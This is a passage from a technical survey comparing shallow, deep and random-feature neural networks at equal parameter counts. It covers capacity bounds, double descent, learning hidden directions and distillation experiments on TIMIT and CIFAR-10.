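Each of these theorems concerns a particular target. A broader comparison is possible through the VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), a standard measure of capacity. It is the largest number of points, suitably chosen, for which some setting of the parameters produces every possible assignment of two labels. For ReLU networks with W parameters and L layers, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, prove that the largest possible VC dimension lies between

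c · W L log(W/L) and C · W L log W,

where c and C are constants. At a fixed parameter count, the maximum capacity therefore grows almost in proportion to depth. The activation function matters here. With threshold units, which output only 0 or 1, the VC dimension is of order W log W at any depth.

The lower bound comes from a network that stores labels as the binary digits of its first-layer weights. The first layer selects the weight for the given input, and later layers extract that weight's digits one by one. By the formulas in the proof, such a network with 1,322 parameters and 53 layers can label 10,000 points in every possible way. A random-feature model with 1,322 trainable parameters can do this for at most 1,322 points, because its output is linear in those parameters.

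Szymanski, McCane and Albert (2018), in *The effect of the choice of neural network depth and breadth*, counted the distinct functions that tiny networks can produce, comparing one hidden layer of four units with two hidden layers of two. Both networks have 12 parameters besides the output bias, and each parameter could take only three values. With ReLU units, the shallow network produced 277 distinct functions and the deeper one 689. Part of the reason is that swapping two units in the same layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the function. Four units in one layer can be ordered in 24 ways, while two layers of two can be ordered in four, so fewer of the deeper network's parameter settings are duplicates.

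Greater capacity does not necessarily lower test error, because it also makes overfitting easier, and the classical guarantees on test error weaken as the VC dimension rises. At a fixed parameter count, depth helps only if the additional functions that a deeper network can represent include good approximations to the targets that occur in practice.

The advantage of depth also depends on measuring size by counting units or parameters. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) allows any number of units and limits the weights instead. For ReLU networks, it measures size by the path norm, which multiplies the absolute weights along each route from input to output and adds up the products. Nakhleh and Nowak prove that, for functions of one input, a shallow network can represent anything a deep network can if the shallow network's limit is larger by a fixed factor. The same factor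 works for any number of layers.

In the sawtooth example, if we ignore biases, each application of the tent map multiplies the path norm by 2 + 4 = 6, so ten applications give 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. A network that produces the same sawtooth with one hidden layer of 1,024 units has 50 times as many parameters but a path norm of only about 2.1 million. Nakhleh and Nowak conclude that many separation results depend on how scaling compounds across layers, which lets a series of moderate weights produce a very steep function.

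### Smooth targets and high precision

A sawtooth with hundreds of teeth is an unlikely thing to find in real data. However, the tent map is also useful for building ordinary functions. On the interval [0, 1],

x² = x − m₁(x)/4 − m₂(x)/16 − m₃(x)/64 − …,

where m_k is the tent map applied k times. A network with ten hidden layers of three units can compute this sum up to m₁₀, using two units per layer for the tent map and one for the running total. It has 118 parameters, and its error is at most 4^(−11), or about 0.00000024. With one hidden layer, the same accuracy takes at least 725 straight pieces and therefore at least 2,173 parameters.

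The shallow network needs fewer parameters when a rougher approximation will do. For an error of 0.001, the deep design needs four hidden layers and 46 parameters, while a shallow network can reach the same error with 12 units and 37 parameters. Bartlett and colleagues cite more general results of this kind by Yarotsky and by Safran and Shamir, in which depth saves parameters on smooth functions as the permitted error shrinks. In many applications, noise and a shortage of examples cause errors far larger than 0.001, so the saving from depth may have little effect on test error.

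### Targets that deep networks fail to learn

A more serious objection is that gradient descent may never find the weights that make a deep network efficient. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, prove that this happens for certain fractal targets. Their main example is the Cantor set, built by removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, for n levels. The task is to classify whether a point lies in a remaining piece or a gap. A network with 2n + 1 layers of ten units can classify every point by folding the copies of the pattern on top of one another, so that later layers can process them all at once. A network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many units.

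Whether a deep network can learn this target depends on where the examples from the gaps lie. If many of them lie in the wide gaps of the early levels, a shallow network already classifies a good share of them correctly. If they all lie in the narrowest gaps, a shallow network does little better than chance, and depth gives its greatest advantage in what a network can represent. But the data then occupy a huge number of tiny intervals, and the bends of a randomly initialised network almost certainly miss all of them. The network is therefore a straight line on each interval, and the contributions of the two labels to the gradient cancel.

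The theorem covers networks of realistic size, such as one with 100 layers of 100 units, initialised in the way Malach and Shalev-Shwartz analyse. For a Cantor set of 45 levels, the gradient of this network's expected loss is zero at initialisation with a probability of at least 90%. Gradient descent on that loss then never changes the weights, so the error stays at 50%, even though a smaller network with 91 layers of ten units could classify every point correctly.

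Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjecture that this pattern is general, and that gradient-based training of a deep network will fail on any target on which shallow networks cannot do appreciably better than chance. If they are right, depth helps in practice only on targets that a shallow network can already approximate to some extent. Their experiments on a two-dimensional Cantor set with five levels are consistent with this. Deeper networks made better use of their parameters when the examples from the gaps were spread evenly over the levels, but the accuracy of the best five-layer networks dropped sharply when most of these examples lay in the finest gaps.

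### Targets built in stages

Some targets do give depth a large advantage and remain learnable. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, study functions that reduce many inputs to a few numbers, and those to a single one. In their main example, the d inputs are independent standard normal numbers. The target first forms √d weighted sums of them, z₁, z₂ and so on, each along a different direction. It then computes

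h = (1/d^(1/4)) Σᵢ aᵢ P(zᵢ), with P(z) = (z² − 1) + (z³ − 3z),

and returns tanh(h). With 100 inputs there are ten directions, and the table gives the order of magnitude of the number of training examples that each model needs, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Model | To do better than a constant | For the next improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel or random-feature model | d² = 10,000 (quadratic part) | d³ = 1,000,000 (cubic part) |
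| One hidden layer, trained | d^1.5 = 1,000 (cubic approximation in the ten directions) | d³ = 1,000,000 (terms of degree six) |
| Two hidden layers, trained | d^1.5 = 1,000 (whole target) | None needed |

The kernel method has to work with all 100 inputs. A trained hidden layer finds the ten relevant directions, so the output layer behaves like a random-feature model with ten inputs. The output layer still has to fit tanh(h), which is a complicated function of those ten inputs. A second trained hidden layer can learn h, so the output layer only has to fit a function of one variable.

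Dandi and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, networks with two hidden layers can learn targets of this type when trained one layer at a time with a modified gradient step. The figures for one hidden layer come from a heuristic argument. Simulations support both results. Networks with two hidden layers also showed the step-by-step reduction when ordinary gradient descent trained all the layers together.

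The deeper network needs less data here, but the theorem does not give the two networks the same number of parameters. It makes both hidden layers of the deeper network equally wide, roughly 1,000 units each in this example, so there are about a million weights between them. The network with one hidden layer has 100,000 inner weights. Dandi and colleagues expect that a very narrow second layer would work equally well. The parameter counts would then be nearly equal, and the advantage could fairly be attributed to depth.

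Depth can bring such a gain even when not every layer is trained. Dandi and colleagues describe earlier work by Wang and co-authors and by Nichani and co-authors on networks with two hidden layers, where the first hidden layer has fixed weights. These networks learn targets of the form g(q), where q is a quadratic expression in the inputs, from far fewer examples than a network with one hidden layer needs. In the best result, the number of examples grows as d².

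### Depth when every inner weight is random

Adding layers makes the features more complicated even if all the inner weights are random. Mukherjee and Talukdar cite work by Poole, Raghu and their co-authors showing that deep networks can stretch and bend a curve of inputs by an amount that grows exponentially with depth. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz note that the result on curvature holds for random weights. But complicated features are useful only if they suit the target, and Yehudai and Shamir's exponential lower bound for a single ReLU unit still applies when more random layers are added.

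In *A Class of Random-Kernel Network Models*, Tian (2025) argues that depth can still reduce the number of random features needed. The inner layers of a random-kernel network are kernels, which are exact averages over infinitely many random units. Only the outermost layer uses a finite random sample, and training adjusts only the weights on that sample. Tian constructs a target from two such layers and concludes that a one-layer model needs more random samples by a factor that grows as B², where B is an adjustable number in the construction.

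The proof does not establish this because it treats two bounds on the size of the features as constants. In the ReLU example, these bounds grow roughly as B² for one layer and B⁴ for two, which cancels the claimed gain. Even if the theorem were repaired, it would match the models only on trainable parameters. An actual network would need many more random units to approximate each inner kernel, which would increase both its total parameter count and the computation for every prediction.

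## What theory says about test error when data are limited

When data are limited, many settings of the parameters can fit the same training examples but give different predictions on other inputs. Researchers have traditionally expected this problem to get worse as the parameter count rises. Experiments with meaningless labels show why the count alone is a poor predictor of test error.

### Fitting random labels

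Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. They then trained the same networks on random labels. These labels are unrelated to the images, so test accuracy on them can only be about 10%, the rate of guessing.

| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, real labels |
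|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 76.07% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 50.51% |

All four networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a few times longer than on the real labels. With random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy is about 90 percentage points. An upper bound on this gap that depends only on the network must hold for both sets of labels, so it can't be small for the real ones. This is why bounds based on the VC dimension fail. Neither architecture nor parameter count can explain why the gap changed, because both stayed the same. An explanation has to involve the data and the particular solution that training finds.

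On the real labels, however, architecture predicted test accuracy much better than parameter count did. The Inception network scored 33 points higher than the fully connected network with three hidden layers, despite having 5% fewer parameters. Convolutional networks like Inception apply the same small sets of weights at every position in an image, which suits photographs and also requires more computation per parameter. Depth mattered far less in this comparison. The fully connected network with three hidden layers scored only 1.9 points higher than the one with a single hidden layer, despite having 43% more parameters.

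These results were obtained without measures against overfitting. Training on randomly cropped images raised the Inception network's accuracy to 89.31%, and a penalty on large weights changed it by only 0.3 points. Both effects are small compared with the difference between architectures.

Zhang and colleagues construct a shallow ReLU network that can fit any labels on n distinct examples with d inputs, using only 2n + d parameters. All n hidden units share the same d weights, which reduce each example to a single number. The n biases are spaced so that, when the examples are ordered by this number, each one activates one more unit than the last. The n output weights can then be chosen one at a time to match the labels. The networks in the table take 28 × 28 colour images, or 2,352 inputs, so 102,352 parameters would be enough to fit any labels on 50,000 training images, and even the smallest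 network has nearly 12 times as many.

### Bounds based on the size of the weights

If the number of parameters doesn't limit a network's complexity, their size might. In 1996 Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, proved a bound of this kind for networks of sigmoidal units that classify inputs by the sign of a single output. Let the network have ℓ layers, counting the output layer, and let the absolute weights entering each unit add up to at most A. With m training examples and d inputs of limited size, the probability of misclassifying a new example is at most the sum of two terms. One is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong or gets right by less than a chosen margin. The other is of order

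(cA)^(ℓ(ℓ+1)/2) · √(log d / m),

where c is a constant and further logarithmic factors are left out. The number of units does not appear, so a very wide network can have a useful guarantee if its weights are small.

A wide network with small weights is close to an average of a much smaller number of its units, by the sampling argument behind Barron's theorem. A small network can therefore do almost everything the wide one can, to within the margin.

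Depth makes this guarantee worse. The exponent ℓ(ℓ+1)/2 is 3 with one hidden layer and 10 with three. If cA = 2, the second term is 128 times as large for the deeper network, and reducing it to the shallower network's value would take 16,384 times as many examples. However, the guarantee is only an upper limit on the error, and deeper networks may have much lower error than this limit.

Zhang and colleagues point out that Bartlett's bound does not apply to ReLU networks, whose units have unbounded outputs. They add that later bounds based on other measures of weight size did not seem to explain their results either. Bartlett's theorem still shows that a large parameter count need not cause a large test error. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes experiments from 2015 that showed this in practice. Test error on MNIST and CIFAR-10 kept falling as networks grew past the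 size needed to fit every training example.

### Double descent in a random-feature model

For random-feature models, theory can give the whole curve of test error against parameter count. *The generalization error of random features regression* (Mei and Montanari, 2020) calculates this curve for N random features fitted to n examples with d inputs, in the limit where all three grow in fixed proportion. As N increases, the error falls, rises to a peak at N = n, and falls again, a pattern called double descent. The peak is at the interpolation threshold, the smallest number of features with which the model can fit all the training labels exactly.

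The peak can be explained using a table Z of feature values, with a row for each of the n training examples and a column for each of the N features. The output weights can be split into separate directions, each with a singular value s of Z. Moving the weights by one unit along a direction changes the training predictions by s, so fitting a part of the labels of size u requires moving them by u/s. If the labels contain noise with standard deviation τ, the noise shifts the fitted weights by about τ/s in each direction, and their total variance is τ² times the sum of 1/s².

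When there are far fewer features than examples, many examples constrain each weight, the singular values are all large, and the noise mostly averages out. When the number of features N equals the number of examples n, there is exactly one solution, and it fits the noise in every label. A square random table almost always has a singular value close to zero, so the weights along the corresponding direction become very large. These weights barely affect the training predictions beyond fitting the noise, but they can greatly change predictions on new inputs. When there are far more features than examples, many solutions fit the labels, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest weights. The fit is spread across many features, and the smallest singular value is again well above zero.

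A simplified case gives concrete numbers. If the features were independent standard normal numbers, the noise would add an expected

τ² · N/(n − N − 1) for N < n − 1, and τ² · n/(N − n − 1) for N > n + 1

to the squared test error. With 100 examples, this is 1.0τ² for 50 features, 10τ² for 90 and 98τ² for 98. On the other side of the threshold it is 11τ² for 110 features, 1.0τ² for 200 and 0.11τ² for 1,000.

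Mei and Montanari find the peak even when the target is linear and the labels have no noise. A limited number of random ReLU features cannot represent that target exactly, and the part they miss disturbs the fit much as noise would.

### The same count with and without regularisation

Ridge regularisation adds a penalty to the loss of λ times the sum of the squared output weights, where λ is a constant. In each direction, this replaces the factor 1/s with s/(s² + λ), which greatly reduces the noise from directions with small s and barely changes directions with large s. With λ = 0.01, a direction with s = 0.01 multiplies the noise by 0.99 instead of 100, while one with s = 1 multiplies it by 0.99 instead of 1.

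When Mei and Montanari choose the best ridge penalty λ for each number of features N, the peak disappears and test error falls steadily as N grows. Error is lowest when there are far more features than examples. If the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, the best penalty for such wide models shrinks to zero, because the nonlinear part of the features already acts like a ridge penalty. Mei and Montanari call this effect self-induced regularisation.

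A model can therefore have a very high or a fairly low test error at the same parameter count, depending on λ. This can easily distort a comparison. In the example with 100,000 trainable parameters, the random-feature model has 10,000 for each of the ten outputs. If it were trained on 10,000 images without a penalty, it would be exactly at the interpolation threshold, so comparing it with another architecture would mostly measure the effect of the missing penalty. Changing the number of images would move the peak in test error, even at fixed parameter counts.

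### Finding one hidden direction

Random-feature models are also limited by the number of examples they need to learn complicated targets, and regularisation cannot remove this limit. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that it remains even with unlimited features, so adding parameters cannot overcome it. A network that trains its inner weights can avoid the limit if the target depends on only a few directions in the input space.

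In a single-index model, the target is y = g(w* · x), where w* is an unknown unit vector and g is a function of one variable. Here, x has d independent standard normal coordinates. According to *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025), kernel methods need on the order of d^p examples when g is a polynomial of degree p. A network that finds w* then only has to fit g, which depends on one variable instead of d.

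The first gradient step already contains information about w*. If the network's initial output is close to zero, the step moves a unit's inner weights w by a multiple of the average of

y · σ′(w · x) · x

over the training examples. Parts of x unrelated to the target tend to cancel in this average, which leaves a push towards w*. The strength of the push depends on the information exponent s. To find it, one writes g as a sum of the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on, plus a constant, and takes the lowest degree that appears. The push is proportional to (w · w*)^(s−1) if w also has length 1.

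A random direction has an overlap of about 1/√d with w*, which is 0.1 for 100 inputs. With that many inputs, the relative strength of the push is 1 for s = 1, 0.1 for s = 2 and 0.01 for s = 3. The random error in an average over n examples is about √(d/n) long. For the push to exceed this error in a single step, n must be of order d^s.

Two cubic targets show how much the exponent matters. The first, z³, equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z, so it has a linear term and s = 1, while the second, z³ − 3z, has s = 3. The table gives orders of magnitude for 100 inputs, without constants or logarithmic factors.

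| Method | Examples for z³ | Examples for z³ − 3z |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | d³ = 1,000,000 | d³ = 1,000,000 |
| Trained network, direction found in one step | d = 100 | d³ = 1,000,000 |
| Trained network, examples reused | d = 100 | d = 100 |

Taking many steps helps with the second target, but methods that use the labels only through averages like the one above still need at least about d^(s/2), or 1,000, examples. Reusing examples avoids this limit. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) describes results from 2024 in which networks learn polynomial targets from roughly d examples by using higher-order terms in the gradient. After one step on an example, the network's output depends on that example's label, so a second step on it involves products such as y². The square of z³ − 3z has a quadratic term, which produces a much stronger push than the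 original function.

Guarantees for particular training procedures can be far weaker than these figures. The bound in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow* is of order d^(s/2+2). For z³, that gives 100,000 examples, a tenth of what the kernel needs, but for z³ − 3z it gives 10 million, more than the kernel needs.

### Several directions and staircases

A multi-index model depends on r hidden directions instead of one. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a shallow network can learn a broad class of such targets from roughly d examples when the target is a polynomial of fixed degree and the number of directions is fixed. An earlier general result for neural networks needed about d² examples. No method can succeed with substantially fewer than d, since even one unknown direction consists of d numbers.

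Training has two stages, first the inner weights and then the output weights. Near the start, each gradient step in the first stage approximately multiplies a unit's inner weights by the matrix

M = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

apart from a constant factor, where ℓᵢ is the slope of the loss on example i when the prediction is zero. For squared loss, ℓᵢ is proportional to the label. With unlimited data, M would have nonzero eigenvalues only for directions within the hidden subspace, the space spanned by the r directions. Limited data add smaller eigenvalues for irrelevant directions. Repeated multiplication by M, a procedure known as power iteration, therefore strengthens the hidden directions relative to the noise.

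The first stage has to run for the right number of steps. Suppose the weights start with equal parts of two hidden directions, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.8, and of noise whose largest eigenvalue is 0.4. After ten multiplications, the noise is only 0.1% as strong as the weaker hidden direction, which still has 11% of the strength of the stronger one. After 50, the weaker direction has almost vanished and all units point the same way. Zhang, Wang and colleagues stop the first stage when the noise is small but the units still cover every hidden direction.

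Their theorem requires M to detect all r directions, and whether it does depends on the loss. With squared loss, the target z³ − 3z makes the ideal M zero, because the function takes opposite values at x and −x. A loss that treats positive and negative labels differently can avoid this. Choosing such a loss takes some knowledge of the target, although Zhang, Wang and colleagues expect that the choice need not be very specialised.

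For some targets, learning one direction makes the next easier to find. One example is the staircase function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each input is −1 or 1. The linear term first makes the units sensitive to x₁. The product x₁x₂ then pushes them towards x₂, and the triple product does the same for x₃. If the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, training has to discover all three inputs together. Abbe and co-authors measure the difficulty by the leap L, the largest number of new inputs that must be found at once. Zhang, Wang and colleagues cite a bound from Abbe and co-authors of about d^L examples for d inputs. With 100 inputs, that is about 100 examples for the staircase and a million for the triple product. A kernel gains nothing from the staircase, because it has to fit a product of three inputs in both cases. The theorem of Zhang, Wang and colleagues excludes a related class of targets whose later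 directions become visible only after the earlier ones have been learned.

### When trained networks behave like random features

All these advantages depend on the inner weights moving far enough during training. *A Comparative Analysis of Optimization and Generalization Properties of Two-layer Neural Network* (E, Ma and Wu, 2019) proves that in very wide shallow networks, these weights may hardly move. Although gradient descent trains every weight, the network's predictions stay close throughout training to those of a random-feature model with the same starting weights.

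With m hidden units, each unit has to change only slightly for the network to fit the data. The gradient for a unit's inner weights is proportional to its output weight, so small initial output weights make the inner weights change even more slowly. If the output weights start at ±1/√m, the two models' predictions differ by at most order 1/√m for a fixed training set.

This increases the amount of training data the random-feature model needs. At any time in training, the model's prediction is a combination of n + 1 fixed functions, one for each training example and one for the initial network. Barron's lower bound for fixed functions therefore applies with examples in place of units, and the worst-case error falls no faster than about n^(−1/d). E and colleagues compare this with a shallow network chosen to minimise the training error plus a penalty on its weights, whose error falls approximately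 as n^(−1/2). This is the same gap as between fixed and trained units in Barron's results, and stopping training early does not close it.

This comparison is limited because the lower bound again includes the weakening factor 1/d, and the faster rate is for a network that minimises the penalised loss. Gradient descent may not find such a network. The required width is also enormous, growing at least as n²/λₙ⁴, where λₙ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares the training examples. Because λₙ is never more than 1/n, the width must grow at least as n⁶. For 100 examples, that is about 10¹² units, ignoring constants.

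The scaling of a network's output matters as well as its width. In *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, Wojtowytsch and E (2020) divide the output by the width m, which makes the weights move further during training. The inner weights can then adapt at any width, so networks with the same architecture and parameter count may or may not learn features, depending on how their output is scaled.

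Training the inner weights does not help with every target. Wojtowytsch and E prove that for some functions with limited slope, the test error after training time t falls no faster than about t^(−4/(d−2)), where d is the number of inputs, however wide the network is. With 42 inputs the exponent is −0.1, so at that rate halving the error would take 1,024 times as long. In their experiments, networks of 1,500 units learned a target suited to shallow networks at nearly the same speed for every number of inputs tested. They learned a target built from the maximum of the inputs much more slowly as the number of inputs rose.

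### Learning under every input distribution

In *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, Karchmer and Malach (2025) prove that if gradient descent can train a model with p parameters to learn every target in some class within T steps, whatever distribution the inputs come from, then random features can approximate most targets in that class. The number of features needed is at most a polynomial in Tp/c, where c is the precision of the gradients.

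The proof first converts training into questions about averages over the data. If a limited number of these questions are enough to learn the class, then a single suitable random feature correlates slightly with a typical target. Boosting, a standard method for combining weak predictors, turns many of these features into an accurate predictor.

Karchmer and Malach prefer to read the theorem as showing that gradient descent can succeed under every distribution only for fairly simple classes, though it could also suggest that random features can replace trained networks. The theorem doesn't contradict the results on hidden directions, which assume normally distributed inputs. How hard a class is for gradient descent can depend on the input distribution. Parity functions, for example, are very hard when all binary inputs are equally likely, but much easier when each input is more often 1 than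 0.

The theorem also doesn't show that the two models perform equally well at the same size. A network with 100,000 parameters trained for 10,000 steps has Tp = 10⁹, so even a bound linear in Tp would allow a billion random features. In addition, the features in the proof are drawn from a distribution chosen to suit the class of targets, whereas an ordinary random-feature model uses a standard distribution.

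### Deep or wide when the inner weights are random

Exact formulas for test error also exist for random-feature models with several hidden layers. Schröder, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning*, prove one for ridge regression when the target uses the same random layers as the model. For other targets, they conjecture a more general formula that agrees closely with their simulations.

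When the number of examples and the width of each layer are proportional to the number of inputs, each random layer behaves like a linear layer with added noise:

output = κ₁ · (random weights × input) + κ* · noise.

Here κ₁ measures the linear part of the activation function and κ* measures the rest. For ReLU units shifted so that their average output is zero, the part that is linear in the original input makes up 73% of the variance after one layer, 54% after two and 21% after five.

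This noise can act as regularisation. Schröder and colleagues find that test error can peak where the number of examples equals the number of inputs and again where it equals the width of the last layer. More noise lowers the first peak and raises the second. Adding layers can therefore help or hurt near a peak, depending on the activation function. *Precise Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Random Feature Models* (2023) also derives exact errors from an equivalent linear model and confirms that depth affects both training and test error.

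Schröder and colleagues then compare a deep and a wide model with the same number of parameters. The deep model has m hidden layers of equal width, and the wide model has three, with the middle layer m − 2 times as wide as the other two. They use tanh units and a target with one hidden layer, and calculate the errors from the conjectured formula. The wide model usually has the lower test error. The deep model does better near the interpolation peak, where its additional noise reduces overfitting, but this advantage disappears when they choose the best ridge penalty.

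The deep and wide models have the same number of hidden units and trainable parameters, but different total parameter counts. With 100 inputs, m = 14 and a basic width of 100, both models have 1,400 hidden units and 100 trainable output weights, but the deep one has 140,000 fixed weights and the wide one 250,000. The result therefore favours width at equal trainable count, but doesn't show which model would do better at equal total count.

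Depth is also unlikely to help under the assumptions of this calculation. Ghorbani and colleagues' results imply that, with so few examples relative to the input dimension d, a random-feature model can learn only the linear part of a target, so the more complicated features from additional layers are mostly noise. Those features might be useful with d² or d³ examples, which this theory does not cover.

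Random weights can also capture some of what a network learns in training. *Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features* (2024) extends the theory to structured random weights and describes experiments on rainbow networks, whose random weights come from a distribution that matches the statistics of a trained network. These networks may reach a test error comparable to the trained network's. This suggests that much of the benefit of training can lie in the distribution of the weights rather than their exact values, although obtaining that distribution still requires training a network first.

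## Shallow and deep networks trained at the same parameter count

When a deep network beats a shallow one with as many parameters, either no shallow network of that size computes an equally good function, or one exists and training fails to find it. Ba and Caruana (2014), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, devised an experiment that can distinguish these two cases.

### Speech recognition on TIMIT

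TIMIT is a collection of recorded speech, and the task is to identify phonemes, the individual sounds of the language. Each input is 1,845 numbers describing 15 overlapping snippets of sound. Ba and Caruana trained their networks on about 1.1 million inputs from 462 speakers and tested them on 24 other speakers. They measured the phone error rate, which is roughly the percentage of phonemes a model gets wrong.

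| Network | Trained on | Parameters | Phone error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | Labels | 12 million | 23.1% |
| One hidden layer, 50,000 units | Labels | 100 million | 23.0% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | Labels | 180 million | 23.6% |
| Three hidden layers of 2,000 units | Labels | 12 million | 21.9% |
| Convolutional layer and three hidden layers | Labels | 13 million | 19.5% |
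| Nine convolutional networks, averaged | Labels | 125 million | 18.5% |
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | Averaged networks' outputs | 12 million | 21.6% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | Averaged networks' outputs | 180 million | 20.0% |

With ordinary training on labels, adding depth lowered the error rate, but adding parameters to a shallow network did not. At 12 million parameters, a network with three hidden layers had an error rate 1.2 percentage points lower than a network with one. A shallow network with 15 times as many parameters did slightly worse than the 12-million-parameter shallow network.

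The last two rows come from distillation, also known as model compression, which trains a student network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model instead of the labels. Here the teacher was the average of the nine convolutional networks, and the students had a single hidden layer. The student with 12 million parameters did slightly better than the three-layer network trained on labels. A shallow network of about that size can therefore match the deep one, although training on labels had not produced one that did.

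The student learns from the teacher's scores, or logits, which are the numbers z₁, z₂, … that the teacher computes before turning them into probabilities. The probability of output k is e^(zₖ) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all outputs. If g(x) is the student's list of scores for input x, training minimises the average of

½ ‖g(x) − z‖²

over the training inputs. Scores of 10, 20 and 30 correspond to probabilities of about 0.000000002, 0.00005 and 0.99995. A student trained on the probabilities could ignore the first two outputs at almost no cost, whereas one trained on the scores has to get all three right.

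Ba and Caruana suggest several reasons why training on the teacher's scores works better than training on labels. A label gives only the correct output, but the teacher's 183 scores also show which other sounds the recording resembles. The teacher may correct for mislabelled examples, and it gives less extreme targets where the sound is ambiguous. Shallow networks trained on labels began to overfit before they reached the accuracy of the deep ones, and training on the teacher's scores prevented this.

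The comparison favours the shallow network in one respect, because only it learned from a teacher's scores. A deep student trained on the same scores might have had an error rate well below 21.6%. The result shows that a network can reach a 21.9% error rate without depth, but it does not show that shallow and deep networks do equally well under the same training. Ba and Caruana conclude only that depth "may make learning easier, but may not always be essential".

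The parameter counts are also only roughly equal. A network with 1,845 inputs, 8,000 hidden units and 183 outputs has about 16 million weights, not 12 million. To speed up training, Ba and Caruana gave the students a layer of 250 linear units before the hidden layer. Because this layer is linear, it adds no real depth, but it cuts the small student's stored weights to 3.9 million, a third of the deep network's.

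### The same test on photographs

Ba and Caruana had less success with the CIFAR-10 photographs. Their shallow student needed a convolutional layer and 70 million parameters, about 30 times as many as a single teacher network. It still reached only 85.8% test accuracy, compared with 89.0% for the teacher ensemble.

Urban, Geras, Caruana and colleagues (2016) repeated this test with strict limits on size in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* Their teacher averaged 16 networks, each with eight convolutional layers, and had an accuracy of 93.8%. The students had between 1 million and 31.6 million trainable parameters. For every combination of architecture and parameter limit, the team used Bayesian optimisation, which automatically chooses the next settings to try based on the results of earlier runs. They tuned the learning rate, the scale of the starting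 weights, the width of each layer and other settings this way, which made it less likely that a student did badly merely because its settings were poor.

| Student | 1 million | 3.16 million | 10 million | 31.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 65.8% | 68.2% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Two hidden layers | 66.2% | 70.9% | 73.4% | 74.3% |
| Three hidden layers | 66.8% | 71.0% | 73.0% | 73.9% |
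| Five hidden layers | 66.4% | 70.0% | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| One convolutional layer | 84.5% | 86.3% | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| Two convolutional layers | 87.9% | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| Four convolutional layers | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

Architecture mattered more than parameter count here. A student with four convolutional layers and 1 million parameters was 3.6 points more accurate than one with a single convolutional layer and 31.6 million. At 1 million parameters, going from one convolutional layer to four added 6.8 points. Increasing the parameter count from 1 million to 31.6 million raised accuracy by 1.3 to 8.1 points, depending on the architecture.

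Adding depth helped far less without convolution. Fully connected students did best with two or three hidden layers, and those with five did worse than those with two at the three larger parameter counts. Each convolutional student also has one fully connected hidden layer, so the fairest comparison is between the student with one convolutional layer and the fully connected student with two hidden layers. The convolutional student still scored 13.4 points higher at 31.6 million parameters and 18.3 points higher at 1 million.

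Urban and colleagues also trained 10-million-parameter versions of the convolutional designs on labels. Accuracy rose from 84.6% with one convolutional layer to 91.75% with four, a gap of about 7.2 points. Distillation reduced this gap to 5.3 points. On TIMIT, a shallow student had matched a deep network trained on labels, but on photographs about three quarters of the advantage of depth remained when both networks were distilled from the same teacher.

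### What convolution contributes

Unlike in a fully connected layer, each unit in a convolutional layer receives input from only a small patch of the image (locality), and units at different positions use the same weights. A unit that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, while a fully connected unit needs 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Because the convolutional layer applies these 27 weights at each of about 1,000 positions, the student networks in Urban and colleagues' experiment did very different amounts of arithmetic despite having equal trainable parameter counts.

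*Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (Neyshabur, 2020) measured the effects of locality and weight sharing separately. The shallow design has one convolutional layer, the deep design has eight, and both have one fully connected hidden layer. Neyshabur removed weight sharing from each, then locality as well. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 4,000 passes through the training data.

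| Connections | Shallow: parameters | Shallow: accuracy | Deep: parameters | Deep: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 138 million | 87.05% | 1.45 million | 89.79% |
| Local, weights not shared | 147 million | 85.86% | 3.42 million | 86.07% |
| Fully connected | 256 million | 78.63% | 256 million | 63.62% |

Removing weight sharing reduced performance by 1.2 points in the shallow network and 3.7 in the deep one. Removing locality reduced it by a further 7.2 and 22.5 points, respectively. Locality therefore mattered more than weight sharing, at least on these images.

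The effect of depth also depended on whether the networks were fully connected or convolutional. Of the two fully connected networks, which had equal parameter counts, the deep one scored 15 points lower. Among the convolutional networks, the deep one scored 2.7 points higher with about 1/95 as many parameters. Its lead had been 4.7 points after 400 passes, so the shallow network partly caught up with longer training. Neyshabur concludes that the main benefit of depth is saving memory and computation, because a much larger shallow network can recover most of the lost accuracy.

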